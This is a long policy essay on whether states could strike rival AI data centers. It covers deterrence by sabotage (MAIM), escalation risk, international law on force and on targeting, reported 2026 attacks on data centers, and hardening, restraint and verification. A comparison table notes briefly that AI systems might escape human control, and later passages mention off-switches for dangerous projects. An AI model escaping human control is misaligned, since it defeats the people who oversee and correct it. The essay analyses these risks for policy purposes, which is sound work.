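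Leaders may also put their own survival ahead of the country's. In a war game published in 2024, researchers from CSIS and MIT simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times with nuclear weapons available. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese teams' invasion was failing so badly that it might threaten Communist Party rule. The researchers found that American diplomacy mattered most in preventing nuclear use, particularly offers that let China stop fighting without humiliation.

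That finding is a problem for anyone planning to strike data centers. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would decide who ruled the world, the United States would have to compensate them for losing it. But if the United States attacked because it held the same belief, it would be very unlikely to offer such compensation.

### Whether sabotage could stay limited

MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for deterrence by sabotage, depends on governments being able to threaten each other's AI projects without starting a war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that it could instead make war more likely by creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They reason that neither side would know when the other's AI was about to become dangerous, so suspicion and the risk of misunderstanding would grow.

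Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A country that halts its AI program under threat of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the rival carried out the threat, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first. A missile strike is frightening mainly because it could lead to war, and that possibility would also frighten the country making the threat.

Mazarr later added that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could attack first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM is supposed to keep the peace through states' readiness to attack first.

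Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that deterrence through AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them and may lack the others.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger for a response | The enemy launches its weapons | No agreed level of AI progress |
| Warning | Usually enough time to react | A project could be hidden or misjudged |
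| Known culprit | Almost always | AI could help an attacker hide |
| Ability to respond survives | Very likely | Unclear |
| Response does the intended damage | Very likely | Sabotage might fail, or the target might rebuild |
| Weapons stay under control | Very likely | AI systems might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Yes | Not yet |

Wildeford and Delaney conclude that fear of escalation might stop governments from attacking a rival's AI data centers. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage them to think so by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, and it would be very dangerous if China attacked anyway, because the president would have to start a major war or abandon the commitment.

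Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these comparisons use the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't matter whether the saboteur could survive a first strike or be identified. This is a fair answer about the sabotage itself, but it doesn't address the victim's retaliation. After a missile strike, the victim would know who was responsible and would still have all its conventional and nuclear forces to respond with.

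They argue mainly that a government can use escalation to communicate. A government worried about a rival's project would start with mild sabotage and threaten worse. The rival would learn which activities alarmed other governments, particularly using large numbers of AI systems to do AI research without people, and could choose safer methods. If the rival ignored several warnings and protected its project against further sabotage, other governments would know much more about its intentions before they considered using force.

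Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid, so a vague threat may be enough to protect important infrastructure. But the same threat would presumably help protect American data centers, which makes it harder for China to deter the United States by threatening to bomb them.

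The strongest recent evidence for their view comes from Iran. After American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave advance warning and then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. No Americans died, President Trump thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire began the next day. Both governments had found a way to use force and then stop. The ceasefire lasted about eight months before the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

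Sabotage works less well as a warning when it is secret. Covert sabotage is the least likely kind to provoke a war because the victim may mistake it for a technical fault, but a victim that makes this mistake will not know it has been warned. To send a clear warning, an attacker has to reveal itself, which gives the victim someone to retaliate against. Swaine's simulation suggests that even an open warning can fail.

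States may also lose the milder options of hacking and covert sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect security at the leading AI projects to improve greatly as the stakes rise. A project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, and better surveillance could make it harder for human saboteurs to get inside. If neither option worked, missiles would be the only threat left, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

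They give the example of a government that wrongly believes a rival is training the most advanced AI in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. To keep its threat believable, the government considers firing missiles at the building, risking nuclear war over a mistake. The situation could become unstable even if only some countries lost the milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that hackers have seldom severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between countries skilled at hacking. A country less skilled at hacking might therefore have only missiles from the start.

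Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence entirely. They argue that an unrestricted race to AGI would also increase the danger of nuclear war, for example by helping each side find the other's missiles or leaving leaders less time to make decisions. They can't say which danger is greater. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that their critics are often objecting to the race itself. Even if both pairs are right, a strike would be no safer for the government that orders it.

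### Limited strikes between nuclear powers

Countries with nuclear weapons have fought each other without using them. The most violent recent example was in May 2025. Militants had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck nine sites it described as militant camps, some deep inside Pakistan. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losing some.

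Over the next three days, both countries attacked military targets. On May 10 India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire that day, after urgent diplomacy by the United States and others.

India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 are the best evidence that one nuclear power can bomb another's homeland without causing a nuclear war. Perry World House calls the conflict a rare case and notes how quickly it escalated. India first targeted suspected militants, and three days later it was bombing air bases.

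India and Pakistan had fought two earlier conflicts since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1999 they fought for about two months over mountain positions near Kargil, and India's prime minister ordered the air force not to cross the line dividing Kashmir. In February 2019 India bombed a suspected militant camp inside Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, whom it returned two days later. During the fighting, Indian air defenses mistakenly shot down an Indian helicopter, killing seven people.

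Counting the Chinese and Soviet border clashes of 1969, the armed forces of nuclear powers have openly fought each other in four conflicts without anyone using a nuclear weapon. This is reassuring but proves very little about the size of the risk. If each conflict had carried a 50 percent chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance that all four ended without one. Ruling out a risk above 0.36 percent per conflict, the limit in the worked example, would take more than 800 conflicts without a nuclear war.

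The South Asian conflicts also differ from a strike on an AI program in ways that made them easier to end:

- **Responses in kind.** India and Pakistan are neighbors with similar weapons, so each could answer an attack on an air base by attacking an air base. China has no comparable way to answer an attack on its data centers.
- **Outside help.** The United States had influence with both governments in 2025. No country has as much influence over both Washington and Beijing.
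- **Something to show the public.** Both sides claimed victory in May 2025, partly because each could dispute the other's account of the damage. China would find it hard to claim victory if its largest AI sites had stopped working.

The most important difference is the attacker's aim. India wanted to punish Pakistan and could stop after four days because it had done so. A country trying to hold back a rival's AI would have to attack again as soon as the rival rebuilt, so it could not offer a ceasefire without losing the effect of its strike.

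## When force against a data center is lawful

A strike on a data center would come under two bodies of international law. One governs whether a state may use force at all, and the other, the law of armed conflict, governs what it may attack once fighting has begun. The law of armed conflict binds an aggressor and its victim equally, so a state acting in lawful self-defense can still commit war crimes. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt therefore assess the attacks without asking whether Iran had any right to use force against the Gulf states. A preventive strike in peacetime would have to satisfy both bodies of law, because the strike itself would start an armed conflict.

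### The ban on force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and a state can defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". The United States, China and Russia, the most likely targets, can each veto a resolution authorizing a strike on them. A treaty banning superintelligence would not remove this obstacle, because its members could not give themselves a right to bomb a country that had never joined.

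The UN Charter's ban on threats of force complicates MAIM. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centers might therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked.

Stealing model weights is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that even arming rebels in another country does not qualify. The US government holds more broadly that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense. But copying a file damages nothing and leaves the owner with the original, so it is hard to call it a use of force.

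The victim of a theft could still impose sanctions, prosecute the thieves or expel diplomats, but it could not lawfully bomb the state responsible as punishment. A 1970 UN declaration rules out armed reprisals, so governments that retaliate usually say they are defending themselves. The United States claimed self-defense after bombing Libya in 1986, but the General Assembly condemned the attack.

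If the thief used the stolen model to launch a cyberattack that shut down American power stations and killed people, many lawyers would treat that as an armed attack. The United States could then lawfully use force, but only as much as it needed to stop the attack and prevent more.

### How close an attack has to be

The usual standard for acting in self-defense before an attack comes from an 1837 raid, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and seized and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers think the UN Charter abolished even this narrow right, because its self-defense clause refers to an attack that "occurs". Many others,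 and several governments, think the right survives.

Training a powerful model does not meet Webster's test, since the country that fears it has months to deliberate.

The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel argued that a country facing nuclear weapons could not wait to be attacked. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States could have vetoed the resolution but voted for it. Its ambassador explained that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means, which leaves room for a preventive strike as a last resort.

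An attacker could argue that an AI project differs from Osirak because nobody inspects AI laboratories, whereas the Security Council resolution condemning the Osirak strike noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections. But the case for bombing an AI project is weaker in another respect, because Iraq had signed a treaty not to build nuclear weapons and no treaty forbids building superintelligence.

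Governments have since become somewhat more tolerant, or at least quieter. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defense with Israel. The Council did not condemn the bombing, but that is weak evidence of a change in the law, because the United States could have vetoed any condemnation.

On a wider reading of imminence, an attack is imminent when the defender is about to lose its last good chance to stop it, even if the attack itself is not about to happen. Schmitt and other lawyers have defended versions of this view. The argument is a serious one when applied to AI, because a rule meant to protect states should not require them to wait until they can no longer defend themselves. Webster's standard assumes that a country can wait until the last moment and still act, but it could not do so if a superintelligence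 were able to disarm it first.

But there can be a last chance to stop an attack only if an attack is coming. Schmitt's version also requires the defender to have good reason to believe that the enemy has decided to strike, and an AI project alone does not provide one. If intent were not required, any country could lawfully bomb a neighbor that was about to become much stronger, and China could use the argument today against the United States, which is ahead. A panel of former officials advising the UN considered preventive force in 2004 and concluded that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It recommended that states take such cases to the Security Council, which, for the reason already given, could not authorize a strike on China or the United States.

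Self-defense must also be necessary and proportionate to the threat. A raid on one or two data centers would be easier to call proportionate, but it would achieve too little to count as necessary. A campaign large enough to be effective would be a major war, which the attacker would have to justify by a danger it could not prove.

The law could affect how much help the United States got with a strike, even though it wouldn't physically stop a president from ordering one. Under a 1960 arrangement, for example, the United States has to consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, and a Japanese government would find it harder to agree to a strike that most lawyers considered aggression.

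### What an army may attack

In a war, armies may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty that the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, but the same rule binds them as customary law. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat an object as civilian if its status is in doubt.

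Whether a data center is a lawful target usually depends on its current or planned use. Some armies rely on commercial data centers. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud, and that AWS hosts Maven, an American military system. But a contract between the owner and an army is not enough. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that the particular building has to serve the military, or be all but certain to do so later. They consider it fairly easy to show that a data center contributes to military action, but harder to show that attacking it will bring a real advantage rather than a hypothetical one.

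A data center is not a lawful target just because a company once trained a model there that the army now runs elsewhere. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer interviewed by The Intercept, said a data center could become a target if it was currently training a model that forces were using in operations, for instance to improve how the model classifies objects.

A preventive strike is hard to justify under these rules. The attacker most wants to destroy the site that is training the next model, but that model may have no military user yet. An older data center used to plan an army's supply convoys is a much clearer military objective, but destroying it would do almost nothing to slow the race to superintelligence. The attacker could argue that the rival is certain to give its new model to the armed forces. That argument would be more convincing during a war, or if the rival's government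 had announced such a plan.

The United States interprets the definition of a military objective more broadly than most countries. It includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to wage war, and it bombed the Islamic State's oil business on that basis. By the same logic, an enemy could call a profitable American data center a lawful target because its owner pays taxes that fund the Pentagon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments reject the American interpretation.

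### A data center shared by an army, hospitals and banks

If an air force uses a tenth of a data center's servers to choose targets, while hospitals and banks use the rest, the data center is a "dual-use" object. On the dominant view, the whole building is then a military objective.

An attack is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about which losses inside the building count toward that harm.

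| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian staff killed in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die because a hospital loses its systems | Counts | Counts |
| Destroyed servers that only civilians used | Does not count | Counts |
| Lost civilian data | Does not count | Disputed |
| Customers unable to use a banking app | Does not count | Does not count by itself |

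The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* goes further than the ICRC and argues that a data center's building, servers and data are separate objects, and that an attacker should judge each one on its own.

There is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, but backups can determine whether an attack is lawful. Suppose an air force and several hospitals use the same data center. If the air force could move its work to another site within an hour and the hospitals had no copy of their systems, an attack would gain little and might kill many patients, so it would probably be illegal. If the hospitals had backups and the air force had none, the same attack would be much easier to justify legally.

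The advantage an attacker weighs against the deaths from a strike has to be concrete and direct, and the ICRC, in its commentary on the 1977 treaty, advises disregarding gains that would appear only in the long term. An attacker might claim that stopping superintelligence outweighs almost any number of deaths, but a possible delay of some months in a rival's next model does not fit this standard well.

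The attacker must also take every feasible precaution to reduce civilian harm, including checking what the target is used for and, where circumstances permit, warning civilians who may be affected. Klonowska and Schmitt add that under the ICRC's approach, an attacker able to disable the military servers by hacking would have to consider doing that instead of bombing the building. Most data center workers remain protected civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, leaves open whether technicians who keep a military system running could lose that protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

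### Harm from lost services

People can die far from the explosion, as happened after American-led forces bombed Iraq's power grid in 1991. Water and sewage plants stopped working without electricity, and disease spread. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, trace the American practice of attacking dual-use objects and show how it harmed civilians, using evidence from strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018.

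Modern water systems and hospitals can depend on a data center much as Iraq's depended on power stations. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) raises the possibility that attacking such a data center could therefore violate a separate rule protecting objects that civilians need to survive.

The attacks on Yandex affected people the attacker might not have considered. According to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), a study by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, the outages affected diabetics' glucose monitors. Taxi and delivery apps failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. About 11 percent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan appeared to use Yandex for email.

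Of these effects, only the failure of the glucose monitors is likely to matter legally, because it could injure someone. Lawyers agree that inconvenience does not count as damage, but they have not settled whether a service's failure does if nobody is hurt.

The law requires an attacker to consider only the effects it could foresee, and an attacker will seldom know which services a data center supports. Civilians whose dependence on the site is hardest to see therefore get the least protection.

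### What lawyers said about the 2026 attacks

Iran said it had attacked Amazon's data centers to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a target's military role before attacking it. They found no public evidence that any army was using the sites. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on its bases. The attacks were illegal if the sites had no military use, but if they had one, too little is known to judge whether the attacks were lawful.

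In ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), Moffet and Travers are similarly cautious, calling the attacks "likely war crimes". One of their reasons is that a drone cannot destroy military servers without destroying the civilian ones beside them, which they think could make an attack indiscriminate. On the American view, by contrast, the whole building is one target because nobody can attack its parts separately.

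The cautious assessment is better supported. Iran has not justified the attacks, but its commanders may have had unpublished intelligence, and a war crimes court would want to know what they believed. American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Moffet and Travers, who had too little information to judge those attacks.

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, says data centers should not be lawful targets. Current law doesn't protect every data center, since an army can't protect its targeting system by putting it on a commercial server.

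In *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Just Security, 2026), Marko Milanovic and Schmitt examined the war between Russia and Ukraine. ANNA News, a pro-Kremlin outlet, reported that they thought Ukraine's strikes might be illegal because Ukraine had not shown that the data centers had a military use, though the outlet called the strikes illegal without qualification in its headline.

Kyiv described the Yandex strikes as retaliation, but Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers did not make the Yandex sites lawful targets if they were civilian. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the 1977 treaty, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

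Ukraine had given a more specific reason for its earlier strikes on warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries. President Zelensky said the company used them to supply drone parts, which would make them dual-use objects, as Just Security explained in July. But the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* warns that a campaign of 21 strikes, justified partly by the company's importance to the state's finances, comes close to treating the business as the target. The same concern applies to Yandex. An attacker has to show that each data center it hits has a military role, however useful the company may be to the enemy's economy.

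### Whether location and separation would help

A government also has to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks, as far as is feasible. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine how much danger civilians face in a war.

Locating data centers away from cities would reduce deaths from explosions and fire, which count under every interpretation of the law. It would not protect a hospital that depends on the servers, and many large AI campuses are already outside cities.

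Separating military from civilian computing would make a larger difference. Moffet and Travers compare hosting military systems alongside civilian ones to building a munitions factory in a residential area. Some governments already keep them apart. South Korea has a data center used only for defense work, and The Intercept reports that Microsoft and Amazon reserve some cloud regions for the Pentagon. The duty to separate extends only to what is practicable, and Israel has argued that it can't get the computing it needs from government facilities. If a government fails in this duty, its enemy must still weigh the harm to civilians.

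Separating military from civilian computing makes the military site easier to attack lawfully. A remote campus that trained models for an army and served no outside customers would be a clear military objective, with little civilian harm to weigh against its destruction. A campus with no military role would remain civilian however remote it was. In peacetime, a rival would have no right to start a war over a data center because of its location or customers.

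UNIDIR notes that an army's cloud services may run in neutral states and that attacking them there could widen a war. If Chinese forces relied on servers in Malaysia, an American strike on those servers would also be a use of force against Malaysia, and the United States would need a separate legal justification for it.

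## Whether hardening, dispersal and restraint reduce the danger

A government that fears an attack on its AI program can protect its data centers so that a strike would achieve little, or it can try to convince its rivals that they have no reason to strike. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that protecting the data centers could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

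### Protecting data centers or leaving them exposed

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union left their cities almost undefended against nuclear missiles but protected many of their missiles in concrete silos and submarines, so an attacker could always expect retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited missile defenses for this reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat the largest AI data centers like those undefended cities. A country that could shield its main project might race to superintelligence without fearing sabotage, so they propose formal understandings not to fortify such sites. They also recommend building data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. That would make the threat of an attack more believable, but also more tempting to carry out.

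The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats data centers more like the missiles. It calls for an American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so a rival would have less to gain by attacking. The United States would also develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. If these countermeasures worked, Washington would have less to fear from the rival's progress and less reason to strike first. The strategy is meant only to avoid disaster during the race to AGI, not to win the race or slow it down.

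Mazarr makes a similar proposal, which includes hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, spreading it out, hardening it, defending it and keeping spare capacity. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small, uneven steps, without a single moment when either country must strike or submit.

If AI advances much faster than that, resilience may not be enough. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about AGI Rideout, objects that a country could keep all its data centers running and still be defenseless against a rival that reached superintelligence first. It also questions RAND's description of the strategy as relatively low-cost, because protecting and duplicating sites would take money and engineers away from AI development.

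Another weakness of MAIM is that it depends on leaders knowing about it and believing in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that there is always somebody who "doesn't get the word". A leader who had never heard of MAIM might fortify a data center as an ordinary precaution, without realizing that rivals would see this as a bid for dominance.

### A cluster moves underground

Suppose China starts moving its largest computing cluster into a mountain, and American satellites photograph the tunnels. The photographs would not show whether the move was a defensive precaution or preparation for a race to superintelligence that nobody else could stop.

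Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that burying data centers would work. They estimate that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost as much as several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, and enlarging the site later would be even harder. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

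The delay may matter more than the cost. If an ordinary site took two years to build, an underground one would take six to ten, at least four years longer. In four years, a country whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would have 39 times as much, so a bunker designed for today's largest cluster would hold only a small part of the program.

But construction would give the United States time to attack before the mountain protected the cluster. To see when it might be tempted, suppose, with invented numbers, that American leaders see a 30 percent chance that the project will eventually do their country 100 units of harm. They expect an attack to do it 20 units of harm, including the risk of a wider war. The table compares an attack that would remove the whole danger with one that would remove only a quarter of it because China has many other sites.

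| American choice | Expected loss if an attack removes all the danger | Expected loss if it removes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack before the move is finished | 20 | 42.5 |
| Let the move go ahead and never attack | 30 | 30 |
| If the cluster stays exposed, wait and attack only if the danger proves real | 6 | 28.5 |

If one attack could remove the whole danger, the move underground would make a government that was content to wait prefer to attack immediately, which supports the warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that even rumors of fortification could be dangerous. But if an attack could remove only a quarter of the danger, the United States would do better to let the move go ahead, and would lose very little. This supports the case for resilience, provided the program is already spread out when the digging starts.

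The second case is closer to the present situation, because a strike on one or two sites would delay a national program only briefly. Burying one cluster would therefore protect China from an attack that would have achieved little. The first case would apply if only that cluster could train the next model, or if American leaders believed so.

The example also assumes that the United States would recognize the danger in time to attack an exposed cluster. If it probably wouldn't, both waiting and China's continued vulnerability are worth less than the table suggests.

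Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, is the closest historical parallel. In early 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", in which an Israeli attack could no longer stop its nuclear program. Israel considered attacking that year but didn't. The United States bombed Fordow in 2025. Burying the plant increased the pressure to attack but didn't make an early attack inevitable, and it didn't keep the plant safe.

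### The UAE's redesign

After Iran attacked Amazon's data centers, the United Arab Emirates began to reconsider its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, the UAE will probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of a single campus. It is considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains.

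The designers are also adding air defenses, including interceptors and drone jammers. Other likely measures are blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. It is near an air base that hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran.

The first phase costs $30 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, the full 5 gigawatts would cost $150 billion, not including any extra protection. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or schedule, or how close the government was to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details for security.

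The UAE's redesign is evidence that a wealthy government thinks dispersal and some burial may be worth paying for. It is a poor test of whether these measures would protect a program from a great power. The UAE wants its data centers to survive Iranian drones and missiles, and it can accept losing one site if the others keep running. The United States or China would have to withstand a larger and more capable attacker.

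The UAE's plans also make fortification harder to interpret. Before 2026, a government that buried a data center would have needed an unusual explanation, but now it can point to the Gulf. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the UAE is even considering underground construction for parts of Dubai's new airport. If burial becomes a normal precaution, an American analyst who sees Chinese tunnels will have less reason to suspect a race to superintelligence, but a country that is racing will also have a better excuse for digging them.

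### Showing that a lead would not be used for conquest

Resilience does not address a rival's main fear. If the United States could survive any attack on its AI program, China would have no way to stop it from reaching superintelligence and would have to rely on American goodwill. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make that goodwill believable. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made doing so easy.

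The commitment problem applies here too, since today's penalties might not restrain a country once it has a decisive lead. American intentions could also change if voters elect a new president or if power changes the country's leaders.

Spending money to prove good intentions would not help, because a country that secretly planned to dominate the others would gain even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one would, and so would be willing to spend at least as much. A more useful signal would penalize the country only if it broke its word, or would make breaking it impossible. Patell and Guest consider several measures of this kind.

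| Measure | Why it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | A dominant country may not need a good reputation |
| More power for Congress over the use of force | A president could not easily attack alone | A fast or secret attack might avoid the rules |
| AI models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | They would refuse to help with conquest | Developers can't yet make models obey reliably |
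| American chips kept in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The gains from conquest might be larger than the loss |
| Weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The country could not use them to strike first | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
| Automatic shutdown of important American systems after a first strike | The attacker would punish itself | A false alarm could be disastrous |

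The first three are closer to current policy, although guaranteeing that AI models always refuse would take technical breakthroughs. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, but a law worded like a bill introduced in 2014 might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons. That bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas such an attack might involve no troops and be over in an hour.

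The last three are more speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. Keeping chips abroad is the most practical of the three, because American companies could still use them remotely. But if the chips were worth $36 billion, about the cost of Colossus 2, the United States would lose only about a thousandth of its annual output if it lost them. That would do little to deter a government that expected to dominate the world. The United States might also use its new power to take the chips back, and an enemy might attack them first. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

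Some signals of restraint could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new limits on weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons.

However, a rival may not need complete reassurance. In the model Patell and Guest use, a rival holds back if the chance of later aggression is no greater than its losses from a preventive war divided by its losses from the aggression. With the invented numbers used for the underground cluster, that limit is 20 divided by 100, or 20 percent.

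Suppose China sees a 60 percent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 70 percent chance that the United States would be the country to get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The product is about 25 percent, and suppose that is high enough for China to attack. If American restraint lowered the chance of the advantage being used this way to 40 percent, the product would fall to about 17 percent. If China would wait at that level, restraint would have prevented a war even though China was still far from trusting the United States.

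This is the strongest argument for trying several imperfect measures together. It also suggests that an American government that openly prepared to bomb Chinese data centers could make China think an attack more likely and undo the benefit of those measures.

### What monitoring and agreements would add

Promises are more convincing if rivals can check them. Patell and Guest explain that China would need to confirm both that the American AI systems it knows about can't or won't help with conquest and that the United States has no others. The first is hard to confirm because American developers would not want to reveal how their models work, and because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. The second might require China to track a large share of American compute.

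An agreement could make the underground cluster less alarming. Inspectors could count the chips going into the mountain and install a power meter on site to look for signs of training. The two governments might also agree that the site would run only existing models, or that its owner could expand it only after giving notice. These measures would give the United States a reason to wait instead of attacking before the tunnels were finished, though they would not reveal exactly what China intended.

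Special hardware might eventually enforce some limits automatically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two guarantees for rival states. One would prevent AI development from significantly changing the balance of power among major countries. The other would allow the balance to change but prevent a country's AI from undermining others' nuclear deterrents. The second would restrict the leading country less, since it could become richer and stronger as long as its rivals could still retaliate. Patell and Guest note that the technology could take several years to develop, and that a model without obviously dangerous abilities might still contribute to research that led to new weapons.

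Some ways of protecting data centers conflict with monitoring. Hiding them, one of the steps Mazarr suggests, would make it harder to prove that a country had no secret project. Building more sites and declaring all of them would avoid this problem but give the rival a list of targets. A country whose program could survive the loss of several sites would risk less by sharing that list, so resilience and monitoring can support each other if the resilience does not depend on secrecy.

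Any arrangement would need regular revision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. The same improvements would make a small hidden site more useful to a country that wanted to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not want the standoff they describe to last indefinitely. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections and perhaps off-switches that would let them stop a dangerous project together.

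India and Pakistan have agreed to list their nuclear facilities and not attack them, and neither is known to have broken the agreement in the fighting of May 2025. This shows that rivals with little trust in each other can keep a modest promise. The United States and China could start with a similar promise about a few declared data centers. But India and Pakistan can keep theirs because neither thinks the other's nuclear facilities are about to make that country all-powerful. If American or Chinese leaders came to believe that about one of the other side's data centers, listing it would not protect it.
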